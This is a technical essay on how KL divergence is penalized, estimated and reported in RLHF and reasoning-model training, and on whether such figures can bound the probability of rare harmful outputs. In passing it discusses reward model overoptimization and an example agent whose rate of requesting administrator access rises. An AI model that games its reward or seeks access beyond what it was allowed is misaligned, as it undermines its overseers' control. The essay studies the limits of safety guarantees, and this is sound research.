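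Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, which raised the KL from 0.368 to 0.627 nats in the "yes" and "no" example. A developer who switches to a reward model with more widely spread scores therefore changes the limit even if β stays the same.

GRPO's normalization also makes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward vary between prompts. Yao and colleagues show that, for a reward of 0 or 1, the normalization multiplies the reward's gradient by 1/√(s(1 − s)), where s is the policy's success rate on the prompt. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. If the KL term stays outside the normalization, the penalty is therefore about five times weaker relative to the reward at 1% than at 50%.

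A fixed β does imply a loose limit if the penalty uses the true per-response KL and the reward is bounded (an original derivation). The reference has zero KL from itself, so a policy that does at least as well on the penalized objective must satisfy

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ (gain in average reward) / β

For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit on the divergence is 20 nats at β = 0.05 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. There is no limit known in advance if the reward model has no maximum score or if k1 is used in the loss.

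Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, says that PPO only approximately optimizes the penalized reward. A short run can end with a low KL because the policy had little time to move, and more training at the same β can raise the KL. The learning rate and the noise in each update also affect where a run ends, which may be why Ziegler and colleagues saw different divergences from different random seeds.

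Some methods replace the reference during training. Bai and colleagues update theirs periodically and say that their penalty lets the policy keep moving away from the initial model. If each round reaches its optimum, ten rounds at β = 0.3 give the same policy as a single round at β = 0.03. The formula's limit on the KL from the initial model then rises from 3.3 to 33 nats, while the KL from the latest reference returns to zero each time the reference is replaced.

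### Controllers that aim at a target KL

A developer who wants a particular KL can let the program adjust β. Lambert gives the rule that Ziegler and colleagues used:

e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + K · e)

where K sets how fast β changes. Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured KL is 9 and K is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which the rule clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. The program repeats this after each update.

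Lambert reports that developers have since returned to a small fixed β, or to none in many methods for training reasoning models. Hugging Face has removed this type of controller from TRL, but some developers still use one. *PowerGenie* (2026), a system that designs power converters, multiplies β by exp(α · (KL − target)), where α sets how fast β changes, and keeps β between a minimum and a maximum. Once β reaches its maximum, the controller can't raise it further, even if KL keeps rising.

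A controller holds the estimate near the target, so any error in the estimate makes the true KL miss the target. If the target is a per-token KL, the per-response KL can still rise as responses get longer. In the earlier example, k2 on whole responses gives an estimate of 28 nats when the true KL is 6.7. A controller using that estimate with a target of 6 would restrain the policy much more than the developer intended.

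An estimate with the wrong sign can reduce the penalty to almost nothing. In the earlier example with a minimum response length, the estimate was −92 nats although the text barely differed from the reference's. Because that is far below the target KL, the controller would cut β by 2% at every update. After 500 updates, β would be about 0.004% of its initial value.

The controller also depends on the penalty's gradient. If the estimate is accurate but the penalty is k1 in the loss, raising β does not lower the KL. As long as the KL stays at least 20% above the target, β grows by 2% per update, or about 20,000-fold over 500 updates, and the noise from the penalty grows with it. With k3 in the loss, a controller given an accurate estimate of KL(π‖π_ref) can usually bring the average down to the target, because a strong enough penalty pulls the policy back to the reference.

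## Can KL figures from different papers and methods be compared?

Two of the 2026 papers discussed earlier report almost the same KL. Yu, Wang and colleagues measured 0.082 nats per token between a model and its starting point after 100 updates, and *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* reports a token-level figure of 0.08. The 0.08 was measured on prompts outside the training domain, and the paper doesn't state the direction of the KL. The similar values therefore don't show that the two models moved equally far.

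### What published papers state

The most cited figures come from RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues listed KL values from 1.8 to 19.0 for six policies trained with PPO. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported values typically below 100 for early assistant models at Anthropic. Gao and colleagues plotted reward against KL. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adapted that experiment to open models and groups of reward models, and plotted PPO runs up to a KL of 150. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar experiment on direct preference optimization and two related methods. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new algorithm with PPO by plotting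 reward against KL.

The table shows what each paper states where it presents these figures, including any definition of the KL it refers to there. "Not given" means a reader has to look elsewhere or guess.

| | Direction | Formula | Unit | Prompts | Sampling settings | Uncertainty in KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, PPO | KL(π‖π_ref) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
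| Bai and colleagues | KL(π‖π_ref) | Not given | Not given | Training prompts | Samples drawn during training | Not given |
| Gao and colleagues, PPO | KL(π‖π_ref) | Not given | Nats | Varied instructions, but not whether held out | Not given | Not given |
| Coste and colleagues, PPO | KL(π‖π_ref) | k2 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Rafailov and colleagues | KL(π‖π_ref) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
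| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* | "To" the reference | Not given | Not given | Held-out validation set | Not given | Not given; curves smoothed |

Readers can sometimes work out the unit of a KL figure when a paper doesn't state it. Stiennon and colleagues give a KL of 1.2 for best-of-8. The formula, log 8 − 7/8, gives 1.2 only with natural logarithms, so their best-of-n values are in nats per response. Their PPO values are probably in the same unit. They also mention a policy with a KL of 250, whose task was to write summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. A KL of 250 nats per response would average more than 5 nats per token, which is extreme but possible, while an average of 250 nats per token is not credible.

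When a paper omits its KL formula, the formula is harder to guess because recent papers choose different ones. *MDPO* (2025), a training method for diffusion language models, uses k2 because it is simple to compute and performed about as well as k3 in preliminary experiments. Ou and colleagues also chose k2, because its gradient is stable on whole responses. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a penalty, but if a program logs the penalty as its KL figure, that figure will include k2's bias.

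Figures taken from training samples can also describe a slightly older policy. Amini and colleagues point out that this applies to the usual PPO code in open-source libraries. PPO keeps the current policy close to the older one, so the difference between them matters less than the choice of formula.

The reference may also differ between two runs, because some methods replace it during training, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does in some of its runs. In the "yes" and "no" example with β = 0.455, a second round with a new reference moves the optimal policy to about (0.988, 0.012). The KL of this policy is 0.63 nats when measured from the original reference but only 0.07 nats from the new one.

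### Recipes without a KL penalty

Bai and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. With that coefficient, a KL of 100 nats reduces the reward by 0.1. On their reward scale, a difference of 0.1 between two responses means people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 52.5% of the time.

Many later recipes for training reasoning models set β to zero, and several papers judge this choice without reporting how far the model moved:

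- *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) compares training with and without the KL term. Removing it generally raised the training reward and test accuracy. The paper suggests that the model could focus on reward once it no longer had to stay close to its starting point, but the comparison uses reward and accuracy, not divergence.
- *AGPO* (2026) tests β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Single-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3%. The paper recommends zero, although very long training without the penalty lowered performance. Its table of results has no KL column.
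- *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, uses β = 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. With no penalty from the start, the policy's outputs lost variety early and accuracy stopped improving. The paper's plots of these runs show accuracy, agreement between sampled answers, and entropy.

Accuracy can't replace a KL measurement. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the training objective doesn't depend on the starting model when β is zero. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly half the time and every correct answer earns a reward of 1. A policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference, has a KL of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives one particular correct answer, to which the reference assigns a probability of one in a million, has a KL of 13.8 nats. Both policies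 score 100% and are equally good under the objective. Entropy would distinguish them, but a policy can have the same entropy as the reference and still be far from it.

Developers can measure KL without penalizing it. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs and still reported the KL. This requires running the reference model on the sampled responses, which developers can otherwise skip when they drop the penalty. TRL's GRPO trainer doesn't log a KL when β is zero, so developers who use it have to add the measurement themselves.

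### Where the best-of-n formula comes from

Best-of-n has no trained weights, and papers usually calculate its KL from n alone. The formula comes from ranking the reference's responses to a prompt by reward. A response's rank v is the share of the reference's responses that score lower, so a single draw from the reference is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1.

The best of n draws has a rank below v only if all n draws do, which has probability v^n. Its rank therefore has density n·v^(n−1), compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. The KL between these two distributions is

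∫₀¹ n·v^(n−1) · log(n·v^(n−1)) dv = log n + (n − 1) · E[log v] = log n − (n − 1)/n

since the average of log v for the best of n draws is −1/n. The prompt, the reward model and the language model have all dropped out.

The KL computed for best-of-n sampling grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, which gives 10.0 nats. Reaching 14.0 nats, the KL of the larger final PPO policy of Stiennon and colleagues, would take about 3.3 million responses per prompt.

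Variants of the method need different formulas. Bai and colleagues use log(N/k) for choosing the k best of N responses. With k = 1 and N = 64, their formula gives 4.2 nats and the one above gives 3.2, so two papers could report different values for the same procedure. Some systems choose the best of n continuations after every block of tokens, and the bound then applies to each block. With n = 4 and ten blocks, the bound totals 6.4 nats instead of 0.64.

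*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of best-of-n that chooses among the n responses at random but favors those with higher scores. It matches the reference when it ignores scores and ordinary best-of-n when it always picks the highest, so the KL depends on how strongly it favors high scores as well as on n.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

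The derivation gives every draw its own exact rank. But a response that the reference produces with probability p occupies a range of ranks of width p. If the same response comes up several times, the formula counts the highest-ranked copy as an improvement over the others, although the text is identical. The formula is therefore accurate only if the n draws almost never repeat a response.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show how badly this assumption can fail. In their example, the reference tosses a fair coin and the reward model prefers heads. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n tosses are tails, which has probability 1/2^n. However large n is, the policy can't move further than always returning heads, which has a KL of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The formula grows without limit. These are the values in nats, with an estimator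 explained below in the last column:

| n | True KL | Formula | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 1.403 | 0.687 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 3.615 | 0.693 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 5.909 | 0.693 |

They also prove that the formula is never too low. Suppose a response occupies the ranks from a to b. Best-of-n returns it with probability b^n − a^n, and the reference with probability b − a, so it contributes

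(b^n − a^n) · log[(b^n − a^n)/(b − a)]

to the true KL. The formula's integral over the same ranks is larger by b^n − a^n times another KL divergence, the one between the winning draw's rank and a uniformly random rank within that range. Since no KL is negative, the integral is at least as large as the true contribution for every response, and so is the total. The proof assumes that no two responses have exactly the same reward. Aminian and colleagues report that later work by Mroueh removes this condition.

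The bound holds for each prompt, so it also holds for any average over prompts. It can't come out too low by chance, as an estimate from samples can.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula exceeds the true KL by at most

2n(n − 1) · Σ_y π_ref(y|x)²

The sum is the probability that two draws from the reference are identical. Since n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the limit on the error is four times the expected number of identical pairs. If two draws match with probability one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. At n = 60,000, the limit is 7.2 nats, which is too large to guarantee that the formula's value of 10.0 nats is close to the true KL.

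The error is always large once n is big enough for the highest-scoring response to come up repeatedly. If the reference gives that response a probability of 1%, the true KL approaches ln 100 = 4.6 nats as n grows, while the formula gives 8.2 at n = 10,000. This is most likely to happen with short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on hand-picked prompts, such as a request for the capital of France, and found the formula too high even at n ≈ 20. Exact repeats are much rarer among long, open-ended answers.

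Their estimator uses ε, the probability that the reference gives to the response best-of-n selected:

(1 − ε)^n · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] · log{[1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε}

When ε is tiny, this estimator reduces to the usual formula. When nε is large, it is close to log(1/ε), the KL for a policy that always returns that response. It never exceeds the formula. The paper that introduced the estimator conjectures that its average is never below the true KL. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests, but the paper gives no proof. The estimator can be noisy when ε varies a lot between selected responses.

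### Reinforcement learning appears to use far more KL

Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward. People judged the summaries similar in quality, but the PPO policies had higher KL from the reference. The two final PPO policies had KL values of 14.0 and 18.0, while the highest best-of-n value in their table was 5.2, at n = 512.

Gao and colleagues found the same pattern when they optimized against their small reward models. Both the initial rise in the gold score and its later fall took much more KL with PPO than with best-of-n. They fitted a different curve to each method, with d standing for the square root of the KL:

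- best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β_g · d)
- PPO: gold score = d · (α − β_g · log d)

Here α and β_g are fitted constants, and β_g is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β_g) and the PPO curve at d = exp(α/β_g − 1).

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the reward model's score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL.

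The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the score of the reward model being optimized. Even then, PPO at first needed a larger gain in that score than the other method to reach the same gold score, and its gold score later peaked higher. The optimized score is therefore a better common scale than KL, though not an exact one.

### How much of the difference is real?

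The best-of-n values come from a formula and the PPO values from samples, so part of the gap could be an artifact of that difference. The formula's known error can't explain the gap, because the formula is an upper bound and correcting it would move best-of-n closer to the reference, widening the gap. Beirami and colleagues therefore describe published curves that use the formula as conservative for best-of-n.

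Temperature can have the opposite effect, making the best-of-n values too low. Stiennon and colleagues drew their best-of-n candidates at a temperature of 0.7, and the formula measures divergence from the distribution that produced the candidates. If they calculated the PPO values at a temperature of 1, the best-of-n values omit the divergence caused by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7. With three possible next tokens of probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that divergence is 0.012 nats per token, or about 0.5 nats over 40 such tokens. The omitted amount could be larger for real vocabularies, which contain many unlikely tokens that a lower temperature makes even rarer.

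The formula for the PPO value could matter most. Coste and colleagues used k2 for PPO and state that their two KL scales differ partly because of how they calculated them. Their best-of-n plots go up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, while their PPO plots go up to 150. If they applied k2 to whole responses, there is a limit on the KL that this can represent (an original derivation). The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so

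KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ √(2 · mean of k2)

and a k2 of 150 means a KL of at most 17.3 nats. An apparent 18-fold difference in range would then be at most about twofold. If they instead applied k2 to each token and added the results, the total could be close to the true KL, provided that training had changed each token's probabilities only slightly.

The same calculation shows why it matters that the older papers don't give their KL formula. If the 14.0 reported by Stiennon and colleagues were a k2 value for whole responses, the true KL would be at most 5.3 nats, about the same as for best-of-512. It probably isn't a k2 value, because their reward uses the plain log-ratio, and averaging that gives k1, which is unbiased for samples from the policy. With k1, sampling noise could shift individual values but would not shift the values for all the PPO policies in the same direction.

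There are also good reasons to expect a real difference between best-of-n and PPO. Best-of-n changes how often the reference's responses appear based only on their reward rank. In the examples of Beirami and colleagues, its win rate against the reference was close to the highest possible for its KL. PPO adjusts shared weights using noisy samples, and each update starts from the result of the last one. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

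Response length adds to the difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For a given n, the best-of-n formula gives the same value for a 40-token summary and a 10,000-token solution, but under reinforcement learning, small changes at every token add up. In the earlier example, 0.082 nats per token over 7,538 tokens came to about 620 nats. Best-of-n would need around 10^270 samples to reach that figure.

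Most of the gap is therefore probably real for Stiennon and colleagues and for Gao and colleagues, but the range published by Coste and colleagues doesn't show how large their gap is. Researchers could settle the question by measuring both methods with the same estimator, prompts and temperature. When repeats are rare, the log-ratio of a best-of-n response is close to log n + (n − 1) · log v, where v is the share of reference responses that score lower. They can estimate v by drawing more responses from the reference. For large n, this takes many more than n extra draws, because a small error in v changes the result a lot.

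### KL within one method

KL can work well as a measure of optimization when the method stays the same. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve's constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could also predict the peak score for other sizes. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL. Changing the KL penalty moved a run along the curve of gold score against KL without changing the curve, much like stopping training earlier.

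Other groups found similar regularities. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes with three preference-training methods and seven values of β, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The PPO curve fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL for much of training, and that the lines for different model sizes were nearly parallel.

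Bai and colleagues explain the square root by noting that for small changes to a policy, reward changes in proportion to the change and KL in proportion to its square. In the "yes" and "no" example, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45) raises average reward by 0.05 and gives a KL of 0.005 nats. Moving to (0.6, 0.4) doubles the reward gain and quadruples the KL to 0.020 nats. More generally, for rewards between 0 and R_max, the gain in average reward can't exceed R_max · √(KL/2). Aminian and colleagues apply this inequality to the soft version of best-of-n.

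These results make KL useful for comparing runs that share a method and a measuring procedure, but they don't show that the KL values are correct. If a program reported every KL at three times its true value, both curves that Gao and colleagues fitted would keep their form with different constants and would predict new runs equally well. Rafailov and colleagues even found the same rise and fall when they replaced KL(π‖π_ref) with an approximation of KL(π_ref‖π). But a constant scale error can't turn the best-of-n curve into the PPO curve, so the difference in shape is further evidence that reward depends on KL differently in the two methods.

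A developer can use such a curve to decide when to stop the next run, as long as the reward model, prompts and software stay the same. The stopping point doesn't apply to a program that measures KL differently. For example, a policy with a KL of 10 nats per response has a whole-response k2 of at least 50, and with 40-token responses its KL averages 0.25 nats per token.

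## Does the reported figure support a budget argument?

A budget argument uses a limit on KL(π‖π_ref) to derive a limit on what the policy does. It relies on an inequality about events, where an event is any set of responses, such as all responses that contain working malware. If an event has probability q under the reference and p under the policy, the inequality bounds how large p can be, given q and the KL.

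### Three inequalities

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, compares two general limits on p − q. Pinsker's inequality is

p − q ≤ √(KL/2)

and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is

p − q ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

with the KL in nats per response. Pinsker's limit reaches 1 at 2 nats, and no probability can rise by more than 1, so the inequality is useless from there upward. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit stays below 1 at any finite KL, but at 10 nats it is 0.99998. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker is the tighter of the two up to 1.594 nats.

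Some papers use a weaker version of Bretagnolle–Huber, 1 − ½e^(−KL), which allows a change of 50 percentage points even when the KL is zero. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on RLHF with delays, uses the smaller of this limit and Pinsker's. In its simulations, the true change never exceeded the combined limit, but at small KL the limit was about ten times the true change.

Both inequalities are loose for rare events because they have to hold for common ones too. At 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows an event's probability to rise by 7.1 percentage points. An event can go from 46.5% to 53.5% at that KL, but one that starts at one in 10,000 can't rise nearly as far.

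The two-outcome bound makes use of q. Sort all responses into those that belong to the event and those that don't. Sorting can only reduce the divergence, as in the earlier calculation about refusals, so

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref)

The largest p that satisfies this is the limit. Nobody can get a tighter one from q and the KL alone, because a policy reaches it by making the event more likely and otherwise keeping the reference's proportions. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, show that the inequality still holds when p, q and the KL are all averages over many pairs of distributions, which here means over prompts. They also give a looser limit that needs no equation-solving:

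p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

For an event with a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference, the highest probabilities that each inequality allows are:

| KL per response | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Two-outcome bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 7.1% | 10% | 0.38% |
| 0.1 nats | 22% | 31% | 2.3% |
| 1 nat | 71% | 80% | 16% |
| 2 nats | 100% | 93% | 28% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 100% | 100% |

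### What "KL 0.01" allows

Suppose a training report gives "KL 0.01" and nothing else. If the unit is nats per response, the one-in-10,000 event can now occur in at most 0.38% of responses, which is 38 times the reference's rate but still rare.

If the unit is nats per token and responses have 1,000 tokens, the budget is 10 nats. Making a one-in-10,000 event certain takes ln(10,000) = 9.2 nats, so the budget doesn't limit that event at all. The same budget lets the probability of a one-in-a-million event rise to 76% and that of a one-in-a-billion event to 52%.

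The GRPO run of Latif and colleagues had this problem of units. Its logged k3 average stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, with responses of roughly 750 to 790 tokens. The starting model gave unsafe responses to 15.44% of harmful requests. Someone who mistook 0.0019 for a per-response value would conclude that training could raise this rate to 17.7% at most. Over 790 tokens the total is 1.5 nats, which raises the limit to 93%. Even that limit would be valid only if the KL values had been logged on the prompts used to measure the unsafe rate, and they weren't. Such a loose limit is also not evidence that the model changed, and the unsafe rate after training was 15.25%.

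The unit is not the only thing that "KL 0.01" doesn't specify. The next table starts from KL(π‖π_ref) in nats per response, measured on the prompts and settings that users will have, and changes one assumption at a time. The event's probability under the reference is about one in 10,000 in every row, but in the last row that figure is for ordinary sampling.

| Change | Highest possible probability |
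|---|---|
| None | 0.38% |
| Nats per token, with 1,000 tokens | 100% |
| Some kinds of prompt are five times as common in use as in the measured set | 1.3% |
| The reader asks about the 1% of prompts that changed most | 16% |
| The reader asks about the 0.1% of prompts that changed most | 100% |
| The figure is KL(π_ref‖π) | 1.05% |
| Users always get the most likely next token | 100% |

An average KL of 0.01 nats across prompts is compatible with 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand, where the event can be certain. The average sets no limit on the KL for kinds of prompt missing from the measured set. Latif and colleagues explain that the weights can move a long way in a direction that hardly affects the KL on the training prompts. That direction may matter on other prompts. After the run with the low logged values, the model solved 88% of 200 mathematics problems, down from 93%, though chance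 could explain the drop.

To compute the bound, a developer also needs q on the same prompts. Showing with 95% confidence that an event's probability under the reference is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reference responses in which the event never occurs.

**Direction.** A reader who takes a reported KL(π_ref‖π) to be KL(π‖π_ref) will underestimate how common an event could have become, and the error grows as the event gets rarer. At 0.01 nats, an event with a probability of one in a trillion under the reference can reach 0.05% if the figure is KL(π‖π_ref), but 1% if it is KL(π_ref‖π).

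The same mistake makes the guarantee too weak for behavior that disappears. Suppose the reference adds a safety warning to half of its responses. A policy that drops the warning completely can have a KL(π‖π_ref) of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but its KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite. If a reported figure of 1 nat is KL(π_ref‖π), the policy must still give the warning in at least 3.5% of responses, but a reader who assumes the figure is KL(π‖π_ref) will think the warning may be gone.

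A policy with a tiny KL from its reference under ordinary sampling can behave completely differently from it when the software always picks the most likely token. Suppose a response contains 13 choices between two tokens, and the harmful response takes the first token every time. The reference gives the first token a probability of 0.49 at each choice, and the policy gives it 0.51. The harmful response then has a probability of 0.009% under the reference and 0.016% under the policy, and the KL is 13 × 0.0008 = 0.0104 nats. If the software picks the most likely token at every step, the policy always writes the harmful response and the reference never does.

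Real models are sensitive to this setting too. When Latif and colleagues had their starting model always choose the most likely token, 36% of its responses on one safety benchmark never got past reasoning. With random sampling at a temperature of 0.6, the same weights produced an answer 97% of the time on a test set drawn partly from that benchmark. The opposite error is also possible, because if users' settings exclude a token that the event requires, the event can't happen and the guarantee is weaker than it could be.

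More generally, the guarantee is too strong whenever the reported KL is too low. This happens when a k3 average over whole responses lacks the rare ones, or when the length limit is shorter than the one users will have. If the reported KL is too high, as with k2 on whole responses or the best-of-n formula when responses repeat, the guarantee is too weak. A guarantee that is too weak is still true, so overestimating the KL makes it less useful but not unsafe.

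### Budgets on averages, and an approximation that fails

A KL budget can also limit an average, such as the mean length of a response. *ARES* (2025), a method for training multimodal reasoning models, uses one as a "thinking budget". The argument depends on an inequality that holds for any quantity f and any λ > 0:

average of f under π ≤ [KL(π‖π_ref) + ln(average of e^(λf) under π_ref)] / λ

The earlier reference ends its response with a probability of 1% after each token, so it writes 100 tokens on average. A budget of 10 nats then limits the policy's mean length to about 1,350 tokens, which is a loose limit. The limit also requires the reference's lengths to have a thin tail, since otherwise the average of e^(λf) can be infinite for every λ. *ARES* enforces the budget with a controller, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the KL estimate.

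*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a theoretical paper, assumes a KL budget on fine-tuning and then replaces the KL with half the variance of the log-ratio under the reference. A small KL is not enough to justify this approximation. The two quantities nearly agree when every log-ratio is small, but they can differ greatly even at a KL of 0.01 nats if the change is concentrated on a rare event. When the probability of the one-in-10,000 event rises to 0.38%, the KL is 0.01 nats but half the variance is only 0.0007. If a developer kept half the variance below 0.01 instead, the event's probability could reach 99%.

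### Changes of wording

In the examples so far, behavior changed in ways the KL figure did not show. The figure can also be large when behavior has hardly changed, because KL over text reflects every change in how the model phrases its output.

Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, separate the two for agents. A harness is the software that presents a task to the model and carries out what the model writes. Many different outputs can lead it to carry out the same action. For example, a model can request the same database query as a JSON object or as a function call. The chain rule gives

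KL over outputs = KL over actions + average KL over wordings of the same action

where the average is over the actions that the policy takes.

Suppose the reference writes 99% of its tool calls as JSON and 1% as function calls, and training reverses these shares without changing which tools the agent uses. Each call then adds 4.5 nats, so a task with 20 calls adds 90, even though the KL over actions is zero. The earlier agent, whose rate of requesting administrator access rose from 1% of tasks to 20%, added only 0.43 nats at that step.

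Neither term can be negative, so the KL over outputs is an upper bound on the KL over actions. A budget argument that uses the total is therefore still valid, but if the agent has learned a new format, the total may be far too large to rule anything out. The KL over actions would give a much tighter limit.

It is harder to compute, however, because the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that trigger it, and for free text there are far too many to add up. Mu and colleagues could compute it exactly on simple web tasks because their prompts listed every available action with a one-token code. For coding agents, they sampled outputs and sorted them into categories such as inspecting files, modifying files and running commands.

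Sorting outputs into broad categories can hide the change that matters. If "running commands" covers both listing files and deleting them, a policy can switch from listing to deleting while the KL over categories stays at zero. The categories have to separate harmful actions from harmless ones. They also have to cover every output, including malformed ones, because leaving some out changes the policy being measured.

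The KL over actions also depends on the harness. Mu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter web agent and then reversed the order of the fields in its observations, without changing the fields' content or the agent's weights. The agent's most probable action changed in 52% of situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. A developer who measures KL with one harness can't assume the value holds for the next version of that harness.

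A change in wording can also be a change in behavior. A chat model that gives the same medical advice in a more confident tone may influence the reader more. An agent's own text usually stays in its context, where a change of wording can alter later actions, so wording is irrelevant to a whole task only if everything that happens next depends on the action alone.

### A relative gauge or a certified bound?

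People who report KL without a guarantee can reasonably say that they meant it only as a way to compare runs. If the prompts, formula, software and sampling settings stay the same, many errors affect all the runs similarly, and a run with ten times the KL of another has very probably moved further from the reference. Gao and colleagues used KL this way and got accurate predictions, but they warned against using it to compare methods.

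*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) measures KL from the base model only at the first generated token, on 256 ordinary user conversations. It reports values of 0.0064 for one model and 0.95 for another, a ratio of 149. This is good evidence that the second model changed far more than the first at that token.

The KL at the first token is weak evidence about the rest of the response. The base model opens a block of reasoning with its first token 99.9% of the time, so a fine-tuned model that does the same has almost no divergence at that token, whatever it writes next. The paper's risk scores also come from replies with reasoning turned off, a different prompt format from the one used for the KL figure.

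Comparing KL values between runs can mislead even within one setup. Differences in response length can distort a comparison of per-token values, as described earlier, and a model that learns a new format can have a higher KL value than one whose actions have changed more. A developer can catch the first problem by logging response lengths and the second by reading some responses.

The opposing position is that a KL figure used in a safety argument has to be a proven upper bound. Samples alone can't supply one. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) gets one by controlling how the model generates text. The reference is a "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text, and the goal is to use a stronger model that may have memorized copyrighted books. For each token, the method combines the two models' next-token distributions into one that is as close to the stronger model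 as possible without exceeding a set KL from the safe one.

The program computes this KL exactly, by summing over the vocabulary, so there is no sampling error. By the chain rule, the per-response KL on every prompt is at most K, the sum of the allowances for all tokens up to the maximum length. Unused allowance carries over to later tokens. With a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model and a 70-billion-parameter stronger one, generation took about 1.1 times as long. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the stronger model and the safe one.

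But a certified budget can still be too large to be useful. An allowance of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens gives K = 10, the same budget that let a one-in-10,000 event become certain. This budget limits the copying of long passages more tightly, though perhaps less than one would expect. If the safe model gives a 100-token passage an average log-probability of −2 per token, then ln(1/q) is 200, and the formula of Gerchinovitz and colleagues gives p ≤ (10 + 0.69)/200, or 5.3%. The model could therefore recite the passage in one response out of 19 without violating the guarantee.

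Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) show in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that a stronger premise bounds the probability of every event. If no response has a log-ratio above k nats, then p ≤ e^k · q for any event. With k = 10, the passage's probability is at most e^(−190), which is practically zero. He et al. prove that their method can also enforce this kind of limit.

Vyas and colleagues also prove a limit for KL that needs information about the spread of the log-ratios. If the log-ratio lies within a fraction ε of its mean except with probability δ, then

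p ≤ e^((1 + ε) · KL) · q + δ

Suppose the log-ratio is normal with a mean of 6.7 nats and a standard deviation of 3.3, about the values in the film-review experiment. It lies between 0 and 13.4 about 96% of the time, so with ε = 1, a one-in-a-billion event can reach at most 4.3%. The KL alone would allow 35%. But δ has to be the true probability, and a sample may not contain the rare responses that determine it. (Vyas and colleagues measure divergence in bits. A budget of 10 bits is 6.9 nats, which would let the one-in-10,000 event reach 81%.)

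I think each position is right about a different use, and almost all published figures suit only the first use. None of the training reports discussed so far gives a proven upper bound on per-response KL for the prompts and settings users will have.

If people can recognize an event, testing the policy for it directly often takes less work than using KL. If none of about 800 policy responses contains the event, its probability is below 0.38% at 95% confidence. A certified budget of 0.01 nats would give the same limit, but it would require the reference's probabilities and a value for q. Both the test and the budget have to use the right prompts and settings.

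A certified budget covers every event at once, including behavior that nobody thought to test for. With a budget of 0.01 nats, any event with a probability of at most one in 10,000 under the reference has a probability of at most 0.38% under the policy. But the budget also limits improvement, as Latif and colleagues point out about a similar guarantee based on weights. If the reference is unsafe in 15% of its responses, a policy that stays very close to it will be unsafe about as often.

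### What a report has to state

The two uses call for different information:

| | To compare runs | To support a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and unit | Any, if stated and the same in every run | KL(π‖π_ref) in nats per response |
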